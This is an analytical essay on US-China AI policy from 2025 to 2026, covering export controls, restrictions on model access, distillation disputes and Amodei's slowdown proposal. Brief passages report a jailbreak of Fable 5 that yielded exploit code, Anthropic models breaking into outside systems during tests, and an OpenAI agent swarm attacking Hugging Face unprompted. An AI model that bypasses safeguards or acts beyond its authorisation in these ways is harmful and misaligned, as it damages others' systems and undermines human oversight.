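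Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. The institute moved away from bias and free speech but kept working on biological weapons and cyberattacks. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Chinese ministries had for years made much the same complaint about American export controls, though Lutnick meant rules for American companies.

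The American institute's work changed less than its name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the renamed centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing.

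### The Action Plan on China

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House released in July, says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Chinese scholars of discourse power had attributed this belief to Washington for years.

One section of the plan is titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among the bodies that have proposed rules or strategies for AI. The White House complains that many of these efforts are burdensome, that some contain vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote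 innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

Only the complaint about surveillance standards has much to do with China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that regulation annoyed the administration more than Beijing did. But Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that opposition to Chinese influence recurs elsewhere in the plan. The White House calls denying adversaries computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It proposes new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs or other penalties to make allies comply.

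By mid-2025 the White House had dropped the word "safety" and much of Biden's regulation, but it still took seriously several of the dangers that had led to the Bletchley summit. Its plan warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and calls for CAISI to test for these risks with American developers. It also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems. Federally funded laboratories would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and this requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises.

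### Why drop safety and keep the controls?

The administration did not keep the parts of Biden's programme that applied to foreigners. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and the unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers made no progress after the revocation. Washington restricted rented computing power only in November 2026, and not on AI safety grounds. This record counts against one possible defence of the pretext claim, that Washington used safety while it was convenient and dropped it once it burdened American companies more than Chinese ones. If that was the reason, the administration should have scrapped the duties on Americans and kept the rules for foreigners.

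A simpler explanation is that the controls never depended on the safety argument. Trump's officials accepted the military and competitive reasons for them, so they could abandon the safety programme without weakening the case for the controls.

The two decisions also came from different people. In the Chinese journal article *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) give much of the credit to a "technological right" around David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They write that this group believed any preemptive regulation, whether in the name of safety or of rights, handed the initiative to America's rivals. That is nearly the reverse of the pretext claim, since the people in charge of American AI policy thought safety rules would help China.

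The Trump administration cared less about AI safety than the Biden administration did, but it was also readier to sell China advanced chips, including the H200, which complicates the separation between safety and containment. Trade bargaining and Nvidia's lobbying may explain this readiness. But some Biden officials had wanted strict export controls partly because they feared very powerful AI in anyone's hands, and their departure may have made the controls easier to trade away. If so, sincere concern about safety did help to hold China back before 2025.

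All this makes the pretext claim much less plausible, at least as a claim about the American government. Critics can still make it about the Biden years or about American AI companies, as the Global Times did about Anthropic in September 2026.

The American turn strengthened the selective-use claim most. After January 2025 no federal order obliged American developers to report their safety tests. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and back doors. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones and much easier to trick into following malicious instructions. The finding may well be correct, but a government that tests its rival's products and leaves its own companies to volunteer will not persuade the rival that it is neutral. The claim had weakened again by late 2026, when Washington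 was restricting the release of some American frontier models too.

The lock-in claim depends on a proposed safety remedy that would freeze countries' ranking in AI, but in 2025 the American government proposed no worldwide safety rules. The claim still applied to the chip controls, though these were not a safety remedy. The Action Plan also encouraged American developers to publish their models' weights, which Chinese companies could then download. Although the White House hoped that American open models would become the world's standard, a government determined to freeze China's position would hardly encourage their release.

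### How Chinese commentary changed

Lu and Cai's article describes an America that has given up on governing AI. They call its policy "de-ethicalised" (*qu lunlihua*) and say that Washington has built its sanctions into a system. This table condenses part of their comparison of the three most recent administrations.

| | Trump, 2017–21 | Biden, 2021–25 | Trump, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics | Balance between innovation and privacy, safety and freedom | High priority, with protection of civil rights | General ethical demands played down, attention to particular high-risk uses |
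| Regulation | Fewer obstacles to AI | A framework of responsibility | Deregulation, with some risk management inside government |
| Export controls | Protection of technology | Strict controls on chips and models | Tighter controls on China, expansion of American industry abroad |
| Cooperation | New AI alliances | Shared rules with allies | Unilateral action and limited alliances |

Lu and Cai treat American safety policy under Biden as real. They write that his administration sought technological advantage while also building a system of safety governance, and they never call that system a cover for seeking advantage.

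Chinese scholars had been much more critical of that system while it was being built. In 2023 Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi complained of small Western circles that excluded China, and in 2024 Gao Longxu expected the network of safety institutes to become another such circle. Lu was among the scholars who in 2023 suspected Britain of wanting to lead jointly with Washington. These writers worried that the West was making rules without China, but by October 2025 Lu was complaining that Washington no longer wanted rules.

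The comparison is limited because it covers only a few scholars of international relations, and because the earlier texts are mostly about international bodies, while Lu and Cai write mainly about American domestic policy. Lu may also have kept more of his old opinion than the comparison suggests. He and Cai still say that Britain promotes safety testing to gain technological discourse power, and that the European Union wants to lock in control of the global agenda through its AI Act. Their Chinese name for the British institute would translate either its old title or its new one, so their text does not show the name change, which made headlines in London.

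Their view of American intentions towards China hardened. They argue that Washington was content to stay ahead while China was a generation behind, but wanted to start "locking" the gap once DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models came close. In their phrase, the "small yard, high fence" policy became a big yard with deep walls.

Some of their evidence is shaky. They say the Commerce Department began requiring licences for cloud computing, model weights and advanced algorithms in March 2025, but Washington never enforced its rule on weights and left most remote use of advanced chips unrestricted until November 2026. They also interpret the reopening of H20 sales as further containment, because Nvidia would take customers from Huawei. Lutnick had defended the sales in similar terms, so this interpretation has some basis. But if banning and selling a chip both count as containment, it is hard to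 say what Washington could do that would count against the theory.

Lu and Cai acknowledge that two White House memoranda of 2025 kept some risk management for AI used by federal agencies, and they conclude that the administration could not turn all its rhetoric into policy. They also see room for the United States and China to agree on red lines for autonomous weapons, compatible methods of testing models and an emergency channel, though they expect unofficial contacts to achieve more than governments.

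### China as the defender of governance

If America had abandoned AI governance, China could present itself as the country that still wanted it. Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese action plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American one. Just Security notes that the Chinese plan calls for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and names no other country. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds the American plan antagonistic even towards partners, who appear in it largely as customers or obstacles.

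China had claimed this role before Trump returned to office. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for international rules and objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies. But in 2023 Beijing was competing with an American president who had his own safety programme, and by July 2025 it had almost no competition on the subject.

Geopolitical Monitor suspects that China aims to spread its technology and influence abroad before Washington can set the agenda. Lu and Cai's advice partly fits this view. They urge Beijing to use its proposals to gain a new "normative advantage", and they praise Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025 for helping China win more discourse power. Chinese scholars had attributed a similar motive to Western safety diplomacy. Such a motive does not prove that either side's concern for safety is insincere.

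A year later, the new criticism of America had reached the state press. In a Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies. Xin said that American policymakers were paying more and more attention to containing China, and that safety, governance and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". He sees safety and containment as competing priorities, whereas the pretext claim is that safety talk is a means of containment.

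Xin also said that AI governance must not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. The two warnings are compatible if one is aimed at the American government, which was refusing to regulate, and the other at the company leaders who were proposing a slowdown that would preserve America's lead. Chen's article takes its evidence of danger from those leaders' companies, citing Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests and OpenAI's warning about the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model.

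### Two governments against a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, Trump and Beijing both rejected calls to slow down AI. Mint reports that Trump said in a call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that the critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed: "That could be political people; that could also be China." According to the Global Times, the same warnings served Washington.

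Both suspicions have some logic, because they concern different slowdowns. If American companies slowed down alone, China would catch up. Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that they slow down only as far as their lead allowed, while Washington tightened controls on China. In that case, China might never catch up. Neither suspicion is evidence about whether the danger is real.

The two governments were far apart on that question. The Chinese Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, but it did not call the risk a hoax. Around the same time, China's internet regulator issued an updated safety framework that warned of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and of the need to monitor whether AI was escaping human control. Beijing objected mainly to the terms on which Americans proposed to slow down. It also had a motive unrelated to containment, since it, like Trump, counts on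 AI for economic growth.

Trump was inconsistent. The day before the call, he had spoken of putting "guardrails" in place, according to Chen. In November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that Xi chaired in Shenzhen, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). In July, Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

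The president rejected all global regulation of AI, so he was not using it to hold China down. Three days earlier, his administration had issued limits on rented computing power that were aimed at Chinese companies, but Beijing could object to those without claiming that AI safety was a pretext for containing China.

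## Restrictions on access to American models

American developers keep most of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers receive answers but never the model's weights. A Chinese company that is short of chips can still benefit from such a model by using it for work such as writing software, or by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese labs were using distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute" (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anyone who accepts this has a reason to restrict access to models as well as chips.

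Chinese writers who already saw the chip controls as containment saw restrictions on models as the next barrier. But models also became much better at hacking in 2026, so people who cared only about misuse would have wanted to restrict them too. Either containment or concern about misuse could explain the move from restricting chips to restricting models, so the details of each restriction are better evidence of motive than the general trend.

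### Anthropic's ownership rule

OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in July 2024. Anthropic already refused to sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country where Anthropic does not sell. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, therefore lost access too. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes this as the first time a major American AI company had publicly blocked customers based on their ownership, and says it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

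No law required the rule. It was also broader than the affiliates rule the Commerce Department issued later that month, because it covered the subsidiaries of all Chinese companies, not just those of blacklisted ones.

Anthropic gave its security and competitive reasons in the same paragraph. It wrote that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries might use its models to build products for the Chinese military. They might also distil its models, it wrote, and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. China's 2017 intelligence law does require organisations to support intelligence work. The worry about competition would apply to any strong rival. The lost revenue suggests that Anthropic wasn't simply after money, although a company may give up sales today to slow a competitor.

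Chhabra's testimony makes the two motives harder to separate. He cited the ownership rule as an example of a company putting American national security first, and recommended that the United States and its allies keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI. If China's possession of frontier AI is itself the threat, then holding back Chinese competitors is a security measure. Anthropic also presented the rule as a matter of safety, writing that the "safety and security of AI development" required a collective commitment to preventing misuse by authoritarian adversaries. That statement is especially useful to Chinese critics because a company that describes itself as an AI safety company used the word "safety" to justify a restriction on a country it named.

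The announcement also called China an "adversarial nation". Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, wrote that the company's anti-China statements accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported the rule and Anthropic's national security reasons for it. The Commerce Ministry responded more sharply a year later, accusing some American AI companies of abusing their market dominance through "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

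That complaint is about monopoly, and customers in Singapore or Brazil could make it too. It is also somewhat awkward for Beijing, because China requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public and has kept American ones out. Anthropic's rule mattered mainly to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company said it would not release the model widely because people might misuse it. Instead it gave access to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

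*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), published on the website China-US Focus, calls the arrangement "an exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out of frontier technology. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The article describes the limited release as an attempt to preserve America's lead through monopoly and as part of a "comprehensive escalation of technological containment". Li concludes that China needs technology it can develop and control by itself, because a blockade covering models, computing power and technical standards would gravely threaten its security.

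Li accepts that such models are dangerous. The article says they can penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence, and Li worries about who controls them for this reason. In this military version of the lock-in claim, a model that can break into a power grid gives its owner power over other countries, and withholding the model from them on safety grounds preserves that power.

The article is less convincing about what Anthropic should have done. Li criticises the United States for letting a few companies develop AI with little regulation, but publishing a powerful hacking tool would have been more reckless than withholding it. Li's general remedy is multilateral cooperation, which in practice could include warning Chinese banks and power companies about the flaws the model found. Many of these companies run the same software as their American counterparts and can install fixes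 once they are public, but Glasswing partners may learn of a flaw earlier.

The case for a security motive is strong here, because Anthropic also withheld Mythos from nearly all of its American customers and gave up the revenue from them. The competitive benefit went to the partners, several of which are among the world's largest technology companies. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos in offensive operations supports the selective-use claim more than the list of partners does.

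### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

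Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese developer could already supply everything the order kept from China. But Anthropic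 had an obvious interest in playing the incident down.

The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The US government had already approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, while foreign partners had to wait.

The timing suggests a security motive, since the order followed a particular report and ended after a particular repair. It is hard to find a competitive motive for making an American company switch off its best product. Personal and political friction may have contributed, because Anthropic and the administration had quarrelled earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile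 truce. But Chinese critics could quote Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said when announcing the settlement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu responded in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026), published in China Daily on the day that Washington let some American organisations regain access. They compare the order to Cold War tactics and see it as Washington tightening its grip on frontier AI. They also call it "both naive and futile" to restrict AI with outdated export controls. The shutdown supports them on one point, because a company that cannot tell foreigners from Americans cannot apply a rule based on nationality. But if such controls are futile, they are also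 a poor way to contain China.

### When the wall also shuts out allies

The order is weak evidence that Washington was using safety to contain China. Anthropic's terms already excluded Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, so most of the people who newly lost access lived in other countries, such as Britain, Japan and India. Chinese citizens working for American companies also lost access, as did their Canadian colleagues. If Washington had wanted to keep the models from China, it could have named China in the order, as American chip rules routinely do.

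A simpler explanation than containment is that officials were alarmed and used the law they had. Export controls restrict access by nationality, even though nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order would have stopped a Japanese bank from checking its own software while leaving an American criminal free to use Fable 5. A defender of the containment reading could answer that the harm to allies was a side effect. This is possible, but it would mean Washington accepted serious harm to its allies and an American company for almost no extra effect on China.

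The episode supports the lock-in claim more strongly, because that claim does not depend on whom Washington meant to hurt. A single letter from the American government barred every foreign user, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models. The order gave foreign governments reason not to treat access as an ordinary commercial matter.

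Dependence alone does not establish the claim, however, because losing the use of a model for eighteen days does not stop anyone from building one. The shutdown might even have helped Chinese developers, since customers who fear losing access have a reason to choose models whose weights they can download and keep. Losing access would affect the ranking of countries much more if developers came to need the best existing model to build the next one. A country without access would then fall further behind with each generation.

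### The distillation dispute

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026. The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign companies were running "industrial-scale" campaigns. TechRadar (2026) reported that the State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In July, after reports that senior American officials wanted investigations, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the threat of sanctions a typical example of AI hegemony, according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*.

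On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting no later than late 2024. They describe shared premium accounts and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where requests came from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say that these campaigns form the core of the companies' development strategy.

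The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training costs omits the value of distilled data. DeepSeek's paper had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so few specialists had taken it for the full cost of the model.

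Both security and competition appear in the American case, but competition is more prominent. The agencies say the campaigns threaten "U.S. technological leadership". Nick Andersen, the acting director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A narrower gap is bad for American companies, but calling it a danger to the public assumes that Chinese developers will misuse their models.

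Just Security (2026) makes the security argument more directly, saying that the government has its own interest in keeping distilled capabilities from China's military and intelligence services, whatever the companies lose. There is also a safety argument, that a model trained on another's answers to questions about mathematics and code may acquire the skill without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Kratsios made a related point when he said that distillation can strip away guardrails. But according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he mentioned guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

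The Commerce Ministry replied the next day in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports show that those companies extensively distil Chinese models. It accused Washington of tying the interests of individual companies to national security and of using the fight against distillation as a pretext for monopoly. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the Foreign Ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded and as smears.

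The "pretext" here is the fight against copying. The ministry spoke of "emerging risks" in the industry and did not accuse Washington of inventing AI risk. It said China was ready for constructive talks with the US government, but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

The charge of double standards is partly fair. Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights under licences that let others build on them, so an American developer who distils one usually breaks no rule. American labs forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and the six Chinese companies allegedly hid their identities to get round this. Yet American companies have done similar things to one another. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination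 that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training. OpenAI treated this as a commercial matter, and no security agency issued a warning about xAI. American officials would distinguish the cases on security grounds, because xAI does not pass what it learns to the Chinese army.

The geographic restrictions that the ministry attacked also make the use of intermediaries harder to interpret. The American agencies cite it as a sign of bad faith, but a Chinese programmer who only wants help with code has to use an intermediary too, because Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to sell to customers in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that picking out unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", according to Michigan Public (2026).

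The agencies' advice could therefore hurt people who are not distilling models. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and suggest that companies quietly give suspected distillers altered or weaker answers. They want companies to tell legitimate researchers about this, but a researcher in China has little chance of registering as one. Someone in Shanghai who tested an American model through an intermediary could not be sure that the answers were genuine.

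Restrictions on access affect safety as well as trade. In the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026), researchers at the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab in Shanghai warn that a divided research community is losing the shared benchmarks and evidence that governments need to regulate AI. Dai Jiarun, a co-founder of the lab, argues that a model's abilities, its running costs and the access it receives matter more than whether its weights are public. Chinese researchers who cannot test an American model have to rely on the company's account of how dangerous it is, which the company's critics in China are unlikely to trust.

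### China's own restrictions

Chinese authorities and companies have also restricted technology moving into and out of the country. Officials warned of a back door (a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system) in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool. China's internet regulator made a similar accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip, and in both cases outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive is security or industrial policy. A programming assistant reads its user's code and sends parts of it to its maker's servers, so a Chinese company has reason to be careful even if there is no back door.

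Anthropic's terms already forbade Alibaba to use Claude Code, so Alibaba's ban suggests that some employees were using it anyway. Alibaba had other reasons to ban the tool. It sells competing models under the Qwen name, and Anthropic had accused it of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude.

Beijing has also been trying to keep technology and people from leaving. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. By July Beijing was consulting companies about how to keep advanced technology and promising start-ups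 out of Western hands, according to a Financial Times article listed by the Hoover Institution (2026).

Some of China's own restrictions clearly respond to American measures, and a Chinese official could describe them all as self-defence. But the restriction on algorithms came two years before the first broad American chip controls, and the draft export ban of October 2026 might keep leading Chinese models from foreigners, much as the June order kept Fable 5 from them. Like Washington, Beijing has security reasons for its restrictions and gains commercially from some of them, so if that combination proves that American restrictions are containment, it proves that Chinese ones are too.

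## American lab leaders' calls for democratic leadership and their Chinese reception

Several heads of American AI companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe and also argue that democracies must stay ahead of China in building it. Dario Amodei has made this case at the greatest length, and his company, Anthropic, bars Chinese-owned customers. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and Chinese officials and newspapers attacked the proposal within two days.

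### The case for a democratic lead

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the argument briefly in the Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that the only options were for the United States and its allies to lead in AI and spread its benefits, or for authoritarian governments to lead and use it to tighten their hold on power. He asked for better protection against theft, more data centres, clearer export rules and new international norms. He also suggested a fund to help countries build computing capacity if they accepted democratic rules for AI.

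Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about the diseases and poverty that AI might end, but it also proposes an "entente" of democracies. These democracies would develop AI quickly, block or delay their adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would share the benefits with countries that supported them, and eventually their adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. This is containment in the ordinary sense of the word, though it includes an offer to join.

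Amodei returned to the subject of China in January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had alarmed American investors. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said people had misread DeepSeek's low costs, which he thought fitted an existing trend of costs falling about fourfold a year. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that chip controls would largely decide whether the world had one leading AI power or two. He added that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. Chinese critics who make the lock-in claim fear such a lasting lead, which Amodei gave as a reason for the controls. He also wrote that he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, only military dominance.

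Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* followed in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the 38-page essay warned of the "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage. Amodei treated AI-enabled dictatorship as one of the main risks, alongside AI that escapes control. The Chinese Communist Party worried him most, but he also warned about democratic governments and AI companies like his own. He suggested that democracies could slow autocracies by a few years by withholding chips, and use that time to build AI more carefully.

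Anthropic made the boldest statement in May 2026, arguing in *2028* that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It said that if Washington stopped this, it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It described two versions of 2028. In the one it preferred, China would wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models already had, and Chinese AI companies would have hardly any foreign customers outside a few autocracies. In the other, China would be nearly level with the United States and would use AI to strengthen its army, its hackers and its surveillance of its own people.

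In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei explained that he cared so much about the gap because a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and grow by putting countries outside it at a disadvantage. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the coalition would leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

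Containment is therefore explicit in these texts. But the authors' concern about China is also sincere. They believe, and say openly, that a dictatorship with the best AI would be a catastrophe.

People in Silicon Valley who warn of a Chinese threat also rarely call for caution. Some see the rivalry as a reason to develop AI faster. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

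### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because developers were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet.

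He proposed "pacing", which means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. The proposal had three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

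Amodei's plan calls for both restrictions on China and cooperation with it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation and keep a lead "as large as possible", nearly what Jake Sullivan had said about chips in 2022. Yet Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons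 up to a full pause.

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers need more time to make AI safe, so American companies should slow down.
2. If they slow down and Chinese companies do not, China may take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.
4. The United States should therefore slow China down too, by tightening its controls.
5. A lasting slowdown needs China's agreement, so governments should also seek one.

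Step 4 makes step 5 harder. In response to this essay, Lizzi Lee asked what China is supposed to cooperate on while America withholds its chips.

### How much slowing a lead can pay for

Suppose that the follower reaches each level of capability eight months after the leader. If the leader slows down enough to lose six months of progress, and the follower carries on as before, the lead shrinks to two months. In general,

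lead remaining = starting lead − months the leader gives up + months the follower gives up.

Companies can slow down without stopping completely. If they work at half their usual pace for a year, they lose six months of progress, so an eight-month lead would last sixteen months.

| Starting lead | Leader gives up | Follower gives up | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 0 | 2 months |
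| 8 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 6.5 months | 12 months | 0 | −5.5 months (the follower is ahead) |
| 18 months | 12 months | 0 | 6 months |

The third row is closest to the situation in September 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two", but the current lead is too short for that. The last row uses the midpoint of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted to lock in. Even that lead would disappear if the companies used all of it for safety.

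Amodei nevertheless wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. A year-long slowdown could preserve that lead only if China also gave up many months of progress; otherwise the slowdown would have to be short.

China might lose that time by agreeing to slow down, or because America withholds chips and models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies could also slow down because they had less to copy. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without distilling American models and reusing methods that American labs have already proved. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American labs use would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate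 it.

If this estimate is right, American companies can slow down considerably without new restrictions on China, and the fourth step of Amodei's argument is much weaker. But the estimate assumes that China stays short of chips, so it still depends partly on the existing chip controls.

Measuring the American lead in months also leaves out computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much as China. With that much computing power, it could speed up again quickly, so a two-month lead may be safer than it sounds.

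### Why the pairing invites the lock-in claim

If the Americans slow AI development by choice while export controls force China to slow down too, the Americans would also decide when to speed up again. China would gain something if the slowdown helped prevent an AI swarm from taking over the internet, since that would hurt Chinese users too. But China would have no say in how long the slowdown lasted or what anyone did with the time.

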